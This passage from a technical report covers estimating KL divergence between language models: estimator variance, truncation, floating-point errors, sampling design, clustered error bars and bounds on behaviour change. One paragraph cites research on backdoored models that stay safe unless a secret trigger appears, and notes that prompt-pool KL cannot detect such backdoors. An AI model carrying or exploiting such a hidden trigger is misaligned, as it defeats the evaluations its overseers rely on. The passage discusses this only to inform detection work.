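Amini and colleagues compared these estimators on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on film reviews. They trained it further to write positive reviews, took the first two to eight tokens of 512 reviews as prompts, and sampled 4,000 continuations of each prompt from the retrained model. In this report's notation, they measured reverse KL on Q's text, which is a matched pairing.

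The average KL was 6.76 nats. With one continuation per prompt, the standard deviation of this average was 0.16 for k1 and 0.11 for the exact estimator. Variance is inversely proportional to the number of samples, so the exact estimator needed roughly half as many continuations for the same precision. With ten continuations per prompt, the standard deviations were 0.05 and 0.03.

The k3 formula did much worse, with a mean of 6.28 and a standard deviation of 2.54. But this was k3 applied to the probability ratio of the whole continuation, not to each token:

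whole-sequence k3 = log( Q(y | x) / P(y | x) ) + P(y | x)/Q(y | x) − 1

The whole-sequence ratio is the product of the per-token ratios, so it can become very large or close to zero. Per-token k3 instead sums a separate term for each position. Both versions are unbiased in theory, but their variances can be very different.

Suppose a response from P has 100 positions, each an independent copy of the yes-or-no example. The true forward KL is 14.4 nats. The standard deviation is 7.2 for k1, 4.2 for per-token k3 and 74 for whole-sequence k3. Whole-sequence k3 varies so much largely because of one response, 100 "yes" answers. Its ratio Q/P is about 13,800, and P produces it about once in 38,000 attempts. It accounts for 37% of the average ratio, so a sample of 4,000 responses will usually miss it and make whole-sequence k3 underestimate the KL.

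Something similar probably happened with the film reviews. The gap between 6.28 and 6.76 implies that the sampled ratios averaged about 0.52, although their true average is 1. Amini and colleagues attribute the bias to numerical instability and the high variance to rare negative reviews that were likely under the original model but not under the retrained one. A shortage of such reviews in the sample would also lower the mean. Either way, the result is not evidence against computing k3 per token, as the widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm GRPO does.

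### Can the exact estimator have higher variance?

At any single position, the exact estimator never has higher variance than k1, because the exact value is the average of k1 over the next token, and averaging can't increase variance. The variance of the sum over a response also depends on how the terms at different positions vary together, so Amini and colleagues' statement that the exact estimator never has higher variance than k1 is not true in general for the sum.

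Here is a counterexample with two-token sequences. P starts with a or b, each with probability 0.5, and always continues with c. Q starts with a with probability 0.8 and b with probability 0.2. After a, Q continues with c with probability 0.25, and after b it always continues with c.

| Response from P | k1, first token | k1, second token | k1, total | Exact, first token | Exact, second token | Exact, total |
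|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, c | −0.470 | 1.386 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 1.386 | 1.609 |
| b, c | 0.916 | 0 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0 | 0.223 |

P gives each response a probability of 0.5 and Q gives each 0.2, so k1 always totals the true KL of log 2.5, or 0.916 nats, with zero variance. The exact estimator has the right mean, but its standard deviation is 0.69 nats because replacing the first log-ratio with its average removes a fluctuation that would have cancelled the one at the second position.

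In general, let the noise be the total of k1 minus the total of the exact estimator. Then

Var(k1) = Var(exact) + Var(noise) + 2 · Cov(exact, noise)

The exact estimator has the higher variance if the covariance is below −½ · Var(noise). This happens when tokens that Q favours tend to lead to contexts where P and Q disagree strongly.

The loop example from the previous section meets this condition. On P's text, the total has a standard deviation of about 0.39 nats per response with the exact estimator and about 0.18 with k1. The log-ratio is −4.6 when P enters a loop and +3.9 when P leaves it, so the two mostly cancel. The exact estimator adds 1.6 nats for every step in the loop, and nothing offsets these additions.

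The published proof is wrong because it replaces the response with independent copies, one for each position, and then treats the copies as a single response again, which loses the covariances between positions. The theorem requires only that both variances be finite. The abstract of the conference version, *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, still describes the variance reduction as proven and adds no further condition.

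*Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (2026) gives another two-token counterexample, in which k1 is constant and the exact estimator is not, along with a condition equivalent to the one above. It also reproduces the variance reduction in the GPT-2 experiment, so the exact estimator did help there. But the paper improves on it by subtracting only a fitted multiple of the noise from k1. A multiple of 0 gives k1 and a multiple of 1 gives the exact estimator. With one sample, fitting the multiple lowered the standard deviation from 2.05 to 1.90. (These figures are much larger than the earlier 0.11, probably because they are not for an average over 512 prompts.)

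The exact estimator is still a sensible default, mainly because it works on any text. When the text was sampled from the model that the KL divergence averages over, k1 takes almost no extra computation, so an evaluator can compute both totals for every response and check which varies less across responses.

### Keeping only the most probable tokens

In most contexts, a few tokens have nearly all the probability. Storing probabilities for only the k most probable tokens at each position saves a lot of memory, but the computed divergence depends on how the remaining tokens are handled.

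The simplest approach is to leave them out of the sum. The resulting score is no longer a KL divergence, and it can be too low or too high. In the yes-or-no example, keeping only "yes" gives −0.086 nats instead of 0.144. In the earlier three-token example, with P = (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) and Q = (0.80, 0.05, 0.15), keeping P's top two tokens gives 0.165 nats instead of 0.110.

The evaluator can fix the worst of this by adding up the remaining probability under each model and treating it as one extra token, a residual category. The score is then a proper KL divergence again, and it never exceeds the exact value because merging outcomes never increases a KL. The shortfall is the total probability of the remaining tokens under P times the KL between the two models' distributions renormalized over those tokens. If P gives those tokens a total probability of 0.002 and the KL among them is 1 nat, the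 score is 0.002 nats too low. That hardly matters for a model with a per-token KL of 0.1 nats, but it could be most of the exact KL for a nearly lossless copy.

The estimate also depends on which tokens are kept. Suppose P's top 20 tokens have a total probability of 0.95, and Q raises one of P's rare tokens from 0.0001 to 0.1 while scaling all the others down by the same factor. The reverse KL is 0.596 nats, but the estimate from P's top 20 and a residual category is only 0.064, because the raised token is lumped in with the other rare tokens. Zheng, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Right on Q*, avoid this problem when they train quantised models to match the originals. They keep every token that is in either model's top 20 and put the rest in a residual category. They also add 10⁻⁸ to each of the original model's probabilities before normalising, which keeps zeros out of the logarithm. Keeping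 both models' top tokens requires P's probabilities for Q's top 20, so a saved list of P's top 20 is not enough.

Zhang and Ba remove the bias by sampling. They compute the exact terms for the top k tokens, draw one extra token from the rest, and multiply its log-ratio by the total probability of the rest. The estimate is unbiased for any k. It equals k1 when k = 0 and is exact when k is the vocabulary size. The token already in the response could be used instead of an extra draw, but the estimate would be noisier, because that token is usually in the top k and then provides no information about the other tokens.

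In reinforcement-learning experiments with k = 32, Zhang and Ba found that leaving out the sampled term made little difference. Average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets was 42.2% without it and 42.3% with it. A small bias may do no harm in training, but a drift measurement averages over many thousands of positions, which shrinks the sampling noise and leaves the bias unchanged. The unbiased version is therefore usually the better choice for measuring drift.

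### Numerical error

Even an exact sum is subject to rounding error, and the result is least reliable when the models are nearly identical. Yang and colleagues explain that if the probabilities differ by a small relative amount δ, the terms of the sum are proportional to δ, but their total is proportional to δ² because the positive and negative terms almost cancel. A small rounding error in each term can therefore be larger than the total.

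In the example with Q = (0.901, 0.099), the two terms are −0.0009994 and +0.0010050, and their sum is 0.0000056. Storing the four log-probabilities in 16-bit floating point (half precision), which keeps about three significant digits, changes the terms to −0.0009888 and +0.0009766. The computed KL is then −0.0000122, which has the wrong sign and more than twice the magnitude of the true value.

Yang and colleagues found errors like this in PyTorch. They compared a 1.5-billion-parameter model with two 8-bit copies on 16,384 tokens of WikiText, using half precision. PyTorch's standard KL loss, `F.kl_div`, underestimated the mean KL by 19.0% for one copy and 4.4% for the other. It gave negative values at 30.2% and 12.3% of positions. With the default averaging option, it returned exactly zero, because the average was too small for the number format to represent.

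Another PyTorch function, which computes the KL between two categorical distributions, returned infinity at over 97% of positions for both copies. This happened because the softmax, which turns a model's raw scores (logits) into probabilities, rounded about 38% of the probabilities to zero in half precision. The computed KL is infinite whenever Q's rounded probability for a token is zero and P's is not, even though both models gave the token a positive probability.

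These errors can affect which layers engineers keep in higher precision. To find the most sensitive layers, engineers sometimes quantise one layer at a time and measure the KL each time. In the same model, quantising a single layer gave a true KL between 0.000036 and 0.00026 nats. `F.kl_div` gave a negative mean for 24 of the 28 layers and put 19 of the 378 pairs of layers in the wrong order.

Replacing negative KL values with zero, as PyTorch users have often been advised to do, pushes the average up because it removes only the negative errors. The remaining positive values may be just as wrong. Correcting the KL function alone isn't enough either. When Yang and colleagues gave a corrected function the same half-precision probabilities, more than 96% of positions were still off by at least 1%, because the softmax had already lost the information.

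Their solution is to start from the logits, convert them to 64-bit precision before the softmax, and rearrange the sum so that its terms can't cancel each other:

KL(P||Q) = Σᵥ [ P(v) · log( P(v)/Q(v) ) − P(v) + Q(v) ]

The additional terms sum to zero over the vocabulary, since P and Q each sum to one. Each bracket is P(v) times the k3 value for token v, so no term is negative. Some cancellation remains inside each bracket when P(v) and Q(v) are close, and Yang and colleagues handle it with a series expansion. The method matched their high-precision reference at every position for all the quantised models they tested.

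The argument order of `F.kl_div` is also easy to get wrong. KL(P||Q) requires Q's log-probabilities as the first argument and P's probabilities as the second, the reverse of their order in the notation. Swapping the models computes KL(Q||P) without raising an error.

Computing the KL more precisely can't remove numerical differences that arise while running the models. Yang and colleagues compared a model with itself, processing the text once in a single pass and once token by token with stored intermediate results, as in generation. In bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in language models, the true KL between the two runs was 0.0011 nats. A KL of that size between P and Q may therefore come from how the evaluator ran the models, even if their weights are identical.

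## Choosing prompts and trajectories, and putting an error bar on the result

Even when the KL at every position is exact, the score depends on which prompts and responses the evaluator used. An error bar shows how much the score would vary with a different selection. To compute one, the evaluator must first decide which prompts the score should represent. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) defines the KL between two models as an average over a stated distribution of prompts. For a chatbot, that distribution might be last month's user requests.

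### Three sources of variance

Suppose an evaluator takes N prompts, samples K trajectories (complete responses) for each, and averages the per-token KL over all the tokens. To keep the formula simple, let every trajectory have T tokens. The KL at each token is then the overall mean plus three deviations: one for the prompt, one for the trajectory and one for the token itself. If the deviations are independent, the variance of the score is

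Var(score) = A/N + B/(N·K) + C/(N·K·T)

Here A is the variance between prompts, B the variance between trajectories of one prompt, and C the variance between tokens of one trajectory. Using more prompts reduces all three terms, while sampling more trajectories per prompt reduces only the B and C terms. Computing the KL exactly at each token gives a lower C than k1 does, but not zero, because the exact KL also varies across positions.

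For example, let the standard deviation be 0.02 nats between prompts and 0.01 between trajectories of one prompt. Let each trajectory have 500 tokens, with C = 0.0095. The standard error, which is the standard deviation of the score over repeated draws, depends on the design as follows:

| Prompts | Trajectories per prompt | Total trajectories | Standard error (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
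| 50 | 4 | 200 | 0.0029 |
| 100 | 2 | 200 | 0.0021 |
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 0.0016 |
| 200 | 10 | 2,000 | 0.0014 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 0.0005 |

Sampling ten times as much text barely reduces the error if it all comes from the same 200 prompts. For a fixed number of trajectories, one per prompt gives the smallest error, so sampling several per prompt makes sense mainly when prompts are scarce.

Computing the KL exactly at each token, instead of estimating it with k1, helps more when responses are short. For similar models, k1 adds a variance of about twice the per-token KL at each token. With a mean KL of 0.05 nats and 200 prompts with one trajectory each, k1 raises the standard error only from 0.0016 to 0.0019 for long responses, but from 0.0027 to 0.0076 for 10-token responses.

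Studies of benchmark scores split the variance in a similar way. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) separates the variance between questions from the variance between repeated answers to one question. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) measured both for many pairs of models and found that the variance between answers is typically larger when two models answer the same questions. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10–34% of the variance in outputs to repeated sampling from the same model. None of these figures is for KL, so an evaluator should run a small pilot with two trajectories per prompt. Half the mean squared difference between the two scores estimates the variance within prompts, and their covariance across prompts estimates the variance between prompts.

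Published error bars on KL estimates may include only one of these parts. In the GPT-2 experiment described earlier, Amini and colleagues used the same 512 prompts for every repetition, so their standard deviation of 0.11 nats for the exact estimator reflects only the choice of continuations. If the true KL varied between prompts with a standard deviation of 3 nats, drawing 512 new prompts would add an error of 0.13 nats, more than the published figure. Amini and colleagues also found that the noise in the estimates varied widely between prompts, particularly for whole-sequence k3, which was least stable on neutral and negative prompts.

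Miller advises against lowering the sampling temperature to reduce the variation between trajectories, unless the lower temperature is itself the subject of the study. Lowering it changes the model under test, and it can turn variation between answers to the same question, which resampling would average out, into variation between questions, which resampling can't reduce.

### Why tokens are not independent observations

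Tokens in one trajectory share a prompt, topic, language and format, and each token is part of the context for all later ones. If a quantised model handles mathematical notation badly, the KL will be high throughout a long derivation and low throughout a chat about the weather. A thousand tokens from the derivation provide a lot of information about that derivation, but little about how often users ask for one.

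In the design with 200 trajectories of 500 tokens each, the total variance of a token's KL is 0.0004 + 0.0001 + 0.0095 = 0.01, so the standard deviation is 0.1 nats. With one trajectory per prompt, two tokens from the same trajectory share the first two parts, which gives them a correlation of 0.0005/0.01 = 0.05. This sounds negligible, but each token has 499 others in its trajectory. Treating all 100,000 tokens as independent gives

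naive standard error = 0.1/√100,000 = 0.0003 nats

Taking the correlation ρ into account multiplies the variance by 1 + (T − 1)·ρ:

clustered standard error = 0.0003 × √(1 + 499 × 0.05) = 0.0016 nats

The variance is about 26 times as large as it would be if the tokens were independent, so the 100,000 tokens give an estimate only as precise as about 3,900 independent ones would. Making each response ten times longer would hardly help, because the variance between trajectories would stay the same.

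Correlation can also fade with distance. If it fades geometrically and neighboring values have a correlation of 0.8, 200 values estimate the mean about as precisely as 200 × 0.2/1.8, or about 22, independent values. *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot* (Schessl, 2026) uses the same calculation as a conservative bound for conversation turns. With this kind of correlation, longer responses add information, but more slowly than they would if their tokens were independent.

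llama.cpp, a widely used tool for quantised models, reports the naive error. *Perplexity*, the documentation for its evaluation tool, describes calculating the uncertainty on the mean KL by treating the per-token values as Gaussian. For one 4-bit version of Llama 3 8B, the page reports a mean KL of 0.03127 ± 0.00024 nats on WikiText-2. It also reports the share of positions where both models have the same top token, and the error on that share implies about 144,000 scored positions. The standard deviation per token is then about 0.09 nats, close to the value in the example. If the per-token values within each 500-token stretch of that text had a correlation of 0.05, the standard error would be about 0.0012 rather than 0.00024.

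The size of the correction varies a lot. Miller compared naive and clustered standard errors for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. Clustering multiplied the standard error by 3.05 on DROP, where many questions refer to the same passage, by 1.88 on MGSM, which translates the same mathematics problems into several languages, and by 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. The 9,622 questions in DROP therefore gave about the same precision as 1,030 independent ones. Schessl found that resampling whole counselling sessions instead of single utterances multiplied the width of confidence intervals by a median of 1.7, with a range from 0.99 to 4.0.

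In *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (2026), by contrast, allowing for correlation between neighbouring batches of WikiText widened the intervals by at most 9%. The original intervals treated each batch as one unit, so correlation between tokens in the same batch did not affect the comparison. An evaluator can't tell in advance whether the correction will be 9% or a factor of five, but calculating it takes almost no computation.

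### Calculating the standard error

To get the standard error of a sequence-level KL estimate, the evaluator sums the KL over each trajectory, averages the sums for each prompt, and divides the standard deviation of these prompt averages by √N, where N is the number of prompts.

A pooled per-token average needs a slightly different formula because prompts contribute different numbers of tokens:

1. For each prompt i, add up the KL over all its trajectories to get Sᵢ, and count their tokens to get nᵢ.
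2. Compute the score m = ΣSᵢ/Σnᵢ.
3. For each prompt, compute the residual rᵢ = Sᵢ − m·nᵢ, the amount by which its total KL exceeds what its length would predict.
4. The cluster-robust standard error is √( N/(N−1) · Σrᵢ² ) / Σnᵢ.

In the earlier mixture, half the responses have 10 tokens and 1 nat, and half have 1,000 tokens and 10 nats. With 100 prompts of each kind, m is 0.0109 nats per token. The residual is about +0.89 nats for each short response and −0.89 for each long one, and the standard error of m is 0.00013 nats per token. Miller's formula is equivalent apart from a small-sample factor, although it looks different because it sums over pairs of observations within each cluster.

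The bootstrap reaches a similar result by resampling:

1. Draw N prompts at random from the sample, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Take every trajectory of each drawn prompt, repeating those of prompts drawn more than once.
3. Recompute the score from these trajectories, including the division by the token count.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the scores as a 95% interval.

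*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (2026) follows this pattern with 4,000 resamples and fixes the number of questions in each category of subject and difficulty. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for a simple average, but it is more useful for statistics whose standard error has no convenient formula, such as the 99th percentile of the per-token KL. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for these calculations on tables of individual evaluation items.

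The cluster should be the largest group of prompts that the evaluator collected together. If ten prompts are translations of one question or ask about the same document, they belong in one cluster. The evaluator therefore needs to record where each prompt came from. *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?* (2026) had to resample blocks of text instead of documents because the packed data no longer recorded where each document began. Both methods become unreliable with very few clusters, or when one cluster supplies most of the data. Schessl's conversations came from four users, one of whom contributed 79% of the turns, so that study did not cluster by user for its main intervals.

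An interval covers only the variation in whatever the evaluator resampled. Nikolić and colleagues give an interval from −0.89 to −0.39 for one of their correlations between KL and benchmark results. They resampled the 28 quantised models but not the text, so the interval shows how much the correlation depends on the choice of models. Li and colleagues scored between 0.49 and 1.13 million positions per model, but these came from only 48 prompts with two responses each. Their reported noise of 0.5–1.6% comes from repeating the quantisation with different calibration data. Neither the interval nor the noise estimate shows how much the KL would change with new prompts.

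### Variance and bias in the choice of text

So far, the evaluator has drawn prompts at random from the distribution of interest. If the prompts instead come from an unrepresentative pool, the standard error still measures how much the estimate would vary between draws from that pool, but it doesn't include the systematic error, or bias, that the pool introduces. A larger sample from the same pool doesn't reduce this bias.

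Suppose 90% of users' requests are chat, with a mean KL of 0.02 nats per token, and 10% are requests for code, with a mean of 0.2. If all responses have similar lengths, the true average is 0.038. A pool without any code gives an estimate of about 0.02. If the standard deviation between chat prompts is also 0.02, increasing the sample from 200 prompts to 20,000 cuts the standard error from 0.0014 to 0.00014, but the estimate is still about 0.018 too low.

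*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) makes the same distinction between random components, such as the sampled items, which shrink with averaging, and fixed design choices, which don't. It recommends reporting how the result changes under other reasonable designs. For KL, these design choices include the text source and the selection of prompts and positions.

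A fixed set of prompts such as WikiText makes scores repeatable and comparable between projects, but it is unrepresentative of most uses, and people tune their models on similar text. Contributors to llama.cpp conventionally score models on the WikiText-2 test set. For many entries in the project's Llama 3 table, they also used other WikiText tokens to decide which weights to preserve most accurately. This lowered the KL of one 2-bit version from 0.445 to about 0.33 nats, but part of that gain may be specific to Wikipedia articles. Li and colleagues guard against a similar problem by hiding their scoring texts from the AI agent that designs the quantisation.

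A random sample of logged requests avoids these problems if the logs represent the intended use. A stratified sample can be more precise. In the chat-and-code example, a random sample of 200 prompts contains 20 code prompts on average, but the number varies from sample to sample, and the standard error is 0.0041 if both groups have a standard deviation of 0.02. Drawing exactly 180 chat prompts and 20 code prompts removes this variation and lowers the standard error to 0.0014.

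The evaluator can also oversample code prompts to estimate their divergence more precisely, but then has to weight the code average by 0.1 and the other average by 0.9. With 100 prompts of each kind, the unweighted average would be 0.11 instead of 0.038. For one of their checks, Nikolić and colleagues used stratified sets of 1,662 and 1,364 conversations covering instructions, code, mathematics, tool use and several languages.

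**Prompt positions and response positions.** Including prompt tokens can change the ranking of models as well as the size of the score. *KLOD* (Jeong, Kim and Kang, 2026) used several methods to change 3,000 facts in a Llama 3 model and measured how far each edited model had moved from the original. On the prompts used for editing, the mean KL was 2.7 at prompt positions and 15.9 at answer positions for the method LocFT-BF, and 3.8 and 8.4 for AlphaEdit. AlphaEdit therefore caused more drift at prompt positions but only about half as much at answer positions. An average over all positions would depend on the lengths of the prompts and answers.

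Measuring KL only at the first token of each response is fast because it requires no text generation. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) measures fine-tuning drift this way. Using only the first token is the most extreme form of truncation, and in the earlier loop example it captures only about 1% of the forward KL.

First-token scores are also sensitive to prompt formatting. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026), the first token usually opened a block of reasoning, and the original model assigned that token probability 0.999. The training software shortened long prompts by cutting off the end, which removed the last part of the chat template from 30 of 254 prompts. Cutting from the beginning instead raised the mean KL from 1.02 to 1.35 for one group of models and from 2.01 to 2.44 for another.

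Evaluation software often sorts texts by length so that each batch contains texts of similar size. If the evaluator then scores only the first few batches, or stops when time runs out, the sample contains only the shortest texts. In the mixture of 10-token and 1,000-token responses, scoring the shorter half gives a sequence-level KL of 1 nat instead of 5.5, with a standard error of zero because all the short responses have the same KL. Choosing the subset at random before sorting it avoids the problem.

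Some changes affect only prompts that nobody would think to include in the pool. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) studies models with backdoors, which refuse harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger string. It examines the change in the weights because, it argues, methods based on a fixed dataset can detect only behaviour that appears in that dataset. The same limit applies to KL, since sampling more prompts from a pool that lacks the trigger will never reveal the backdoor.

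### Rare trajectories

A random sample from the right distribution can still give a misleading error bar if a few trajectories have a very high KL. Suppose 0.5% of P's responses are of a kind that Q has almost stopped producing, and each has a KL of 100 nats. These responses add 0.5 nats to the mean. If the other responses have a mean KL of 1 nat and a standard deviation of 1 nat, the true mean is about 1.5 nats.

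With 200 samples, the probability of drawing none of the rare responses is 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. The result depends almost entirely on how many the sample contains:

| Rare responses in the sample | Probability | Typical estimate (nats) | Standard error computed from the sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 1.0 | 0.07 |
| 1 | 37% | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 18% | 2.0 | 0.70 |
| 3 or more | 8% | 2.5 or more | 0.85 or more |

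The true standard error is 0.50 nats. If the sample contains no rare responses, the estimate is too low and the error bar is only a seventh of its proper size, because the responses that cause most of the variance are missing from both calculations. The true value is then about seven reported standard errors above the estimate. Bootstrapping doesn't help, since it can only redraw responses already in the sample.

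If a class of responses is absent from n independent samples, the 95% upper limit on its probability is about 3/n. For 200 samples this limit is 1.5%, so an unseen class with 100 nats per response could contribute 1.5 nats to the mean. It takes about 600 samples to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one response from a class with a probability of 0.5%, and about 2,200 to bring the true standard error down to a tenth of the mean.

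Targeted sampling can give a much smaller standard error from the same amount of text. Suppose the rare responses come only from 2% of prompts, such as requests in a particular language, and make up a quarter of the responses to those prompts. The evaluator draws 100 prompts from this group and 100 from the rest, with one response each, and weights the two averages by 0.02 and 0.98. The sample will contain about 25 of the rare responses, and the standard error falls from 0.50 to 0.13 nats. This only works if the evaluator has some idea of which prompts produce the rare responses.

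KL values are often skewed at the level of single tokens too. In llama.cpp's comparison of two 16-bit formats of Llama 3 8B, the mean KL was 0.000025 nats, the median 0.000013 and the maximum 0.0122, almost 500 times the mean. *BiLoCo* reports the 99th percentile alongside the mean, and for one quantised Llama model the 99th percentile was 0.361 nats and the mean 0.086. Token percentiles can still miss rare trajectories. If a class makes up 0.5% of responses and these are of typical length, even a very high KL at all their tokens needn't affect the 99th percentile. Listing the trajectories with the largest total KL and checking what share of the score they account for can reveal such cases.

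Dropping these trajectories as outliers makes the score more stable, but the score no longer estimates the KL. They should stay in the average unless they result from an error, such as a corrupted file or the wrong chat template.

### Reusing old samples

Estimating reverse KL requires new responses whenever Q changes. If the update was small, the evaluator can try to reuse the old version's responses by reweighting them with importance sampling, using weights w = Q_new(y | x)/Q_old(y | x). Amini and colleagues derive this correction for both k1 and the exact estimator, with one weight for the whole response. For the exact estimator, the evaluator can instead weight each position by the ratio for only the text before it. This gives the same expected value and keeps later tokens from adding noise to earlier positions.

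The effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², is a common measure of how much the uneven weights of long responses reduce precision. If the log weights are roughly normal, the effective fraction of the sample is about exp(−2·D), where D is the sequence-level KL between the old and new versions of Q. With a per-token KL of only 0.001 nats between the two versions, 200 old responses give about as much precision as 164 new ones at 100 tokens, 74 at 500 tokens and 4 at 2,000 tokens.

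The effective sample size can be high even when the available text contains none of the responses that matter most, which was the problem in the loop example. Reweighting therefore suits only short responses and small updates, and sampling a few fresh responses is a useful check.

Reweighting prompts is much safer. If the share of code requests rises from 10% to 20%, the evaluator can give each old code prompt a weight of 2 and every other prompt a weight of 0.89. These weights don't depend on response length, but the method relies on the new code requests resembling the old ones.

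### Comparing models on the same trajectories

When several changed models are under comparison, scoring them all on the same text makes the differences between them more precise. Hard prompts tend to raise the KL of every model, so much of the variation cancels when the evaluator subtracts one model's score from another's on each prompt. For scores a and b, the variance of the difference is

Var(a − b) = Var(a) + Var(b) − 2·Cov(a, b)

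Suppose two quantised models' scores differ by 0.002 nats per token, and each score has a standard error of 0.0016. If the evaluator scores the models on separate samples, the standard error of the difference is 0.0023, so the difference could easily be noise. If the evaluator uses the same trajectories for both models and their scores have a correlation of 0.9 across them, the standard error falls to 0.0007, and the difference is almost three times its standard error. The evaluator calculates this standard error by taking the difference between the two models on each prompt and applying the cluster-robust formula to these differences. In a bootstrap, the evaluator must use the same resampled prompts for every model, as in *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* and *Deeper Backpropagation or More Updates?*.

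Wang illustrates the gain with accuracy scores on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. With separate samples and one answer per problem, two typical models must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be statistically significant. Pairing the problems lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4. Averaging is necessary there because each model generates its own answers, so pairing removes only the variation between problems.

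Teacher-forced scores on P's text avoid most of this difficulty because all the changed models process the same responses, so variation between trajectories can cancel along with variation between prompts. For reverse KL, the models share only the prompts, so sampling several responses per prompt helps more than it does for forward KL, especially if there are few prompts.

A table of means and standard errors isn't enough for a paired comparison. In llama.cpp's Llama 3 table, two 4-bit versions have mean KLs of 0.03127 and 0.03195 nats, a difference of 0.0007. If the proper standard errors were five times the published ones, as in the example with a correlation of 0.05, the unpaired standard error of the difference would be 0.0018. The paired standard error could be much smaller, but calculating it requires the scores for each piece of text, or at least the correlation between the two models'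 scores. Miller recommends publishing the pairwise differences with their standard errors and correlations.

Pairing doesn't correct for an unrepresentative prompt pool or for selection bias. If an evaluator scores dozens of models and picks the one with the lowest KL, part of that model's advantage is probably luck on those prompts. Scoring the winner and the runner-up again on fresh prompts gives a fairer comparison.

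The conclusion also depends on whether an evaluator is comparing two particular models or the methods that produced them. Li and colleagues got exactly the same KL when they scored a quantised model twice, but the KL changed slightly when they quantised the model again using the same method and different calibration data. They treat two models as tied if their scores differ by less than this variation. To show that one quantisation method is better than another, an evaluator should quantise the model several times with each method and include the variation within each method in the standard error.

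## What a small per-token score guarantees about whole sequences

Suppose an evaluator uses a matched pairing and measures a mean of e nats per token, pooled over all tokens. If responses average T tokens, the chain rule gives a sequence-level KL of e·T. A score of 0.0001 nats per token becomes 0.05 nats over 500 tokens, 0.41 over 4,096 and 2 over 20,000. Any guarantee about whole responses depends on this product, so at a fixed per-token score it gets weaker as responses get longer.

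### From KL to total variation distance

Total variation distance is easier to interpret than KL because it limits how much the probability of any event can differ between P and Q. The standard conversion is Pinsker's inequality:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(KL/2) = √(e·T/2)

For e = 0.0001 and T = 4,096, the limit is √(0.4096/2), or about 0.45, so the probability of any behaviour can differ by at most about 45 percentage points between P and Q. At 20,000 tokens the limit is √(2/2) = 1, which tells us nothing because probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

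Canonne (2022), in *A short note on an inequality between KL and TV*, recommends a less well-known alternative, which Bretagnolle and Huber published in 1978:

TV(P, Q) ≤ √(1 − exp(−KL))

This limit stays below 1 for any finite KL. It is tighter than Pinsker's limit when the KL is above about 1.6 nats, and at most √2 times as large when the KL is smaller.

| Per-token KL | Tokens | Sequence-level KL | Pinsker | Bretagnolle–Huber |
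|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 500 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.22 |
| 0.0001 | 4,096 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.58 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.93 |
| 0.03 | 20 | 0.6 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| 0.03 | 500 | 15 | no limit | 0.9999998 |

The last two rows use a per-token KL close to that of a good 4-bit model. If such a model had this score on P's own text, Pinsker's inequality would give no information after 67 tokens. Even with the 0.0011 nats that Yang and colleagues measured between two runs of the same model, this would happen after about 1,800 tokens. The lack of a guarantee is therefore not evidence that behaviour has changed.

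The formulas require the true mean, so a cautious evaluator would use the upper end of the confidence interval for e. They also require a matched pairing. A score measured on WikiText gives no limit, and reverse KL on P's text gives a weaker one, T·√(e/2), which comes from applying Pinsker's inequality at each position and adding up the results. For 0.0001 nats and 100 tokens, this weaker limit is 0.71, compared with 0.07 for a matched score.

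### The probability of one behaviour

For a particular behaviour, such as refusing a request, there is a more precise limit. Let p be the probability of the behaviour under P and q its probability under Q. Sorting all responses into those that show the behaviour and those that don't leaves two outcomes, and merging outcomes never increases a KL divergence. Therefore

p · log(p/q) + (1 − p) · log((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(P||Q)

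This is a case of the data-processing inequality. *Fano's inequality for random variables* (Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz, 2017) extends it to any score between 0 and 1, such as a quality rating or the fraction of a response that is in the wrong language, with p and q as the mean scores under the two models. The two-outcome limit is never looser than Pinsker's inequality, because the left side is always at least 2(p − q)². Canonne derives Pinsker's inequality from this same bound.

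With a forward KL of 0.41 nats, a behaviour that P shows in 1% of responses can appear in up to 37% of Q's. Pinsker's inequality gives a looser upper bound of 46%. If P shows the behaviour half the time, Q's rate must be between 13% and 87%.

The direction of the KL matters most for new behaviours, which a small reverse KL limits much more tightly than a small forward KL. If P never does something, the forward inequality reduces to q ≤ 1 − exp(−KL), so a forward KL of 0.41 nats allows Q to do it in up to 34% of responses. The limit is almost the same for a behaviour that P shows once in a million responses. But if the *reverse* KL is 0.41 nats, Q can show the same rare behaviour in at most 4.2% of responses.

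When the evaluator averages the KL over prompts, the limits apply to probabilities averaged over the same prompts. These limits can be far too low for a particular kind of prompt. If all 0.41 nats come from 1% of prompts, the KL on those prompts averages 41 nats, and the models may answer them completely differently.

### How close real differences come to the limits

In the earlier loop example, the forward KL was 0.98 nats over 100 steps. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any event can differ between P and Q by at most √(0.98/2) = 0.70. The probability of ever entering a loop is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 1%, under P and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%, under Q, a difference of 0.62. The two-outcome inequality limits Q's probability to 65%, so the difference is almost as large as the KL permits. Whether the sequence enters a loop accounts for 0.94 of the 0.98 nats.

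The limits are worst-case bounds that hold for every pair of models, but simple failures like this one can nearly reach them. A change comes close to the limits when most of the KL comes from a single behaviour.

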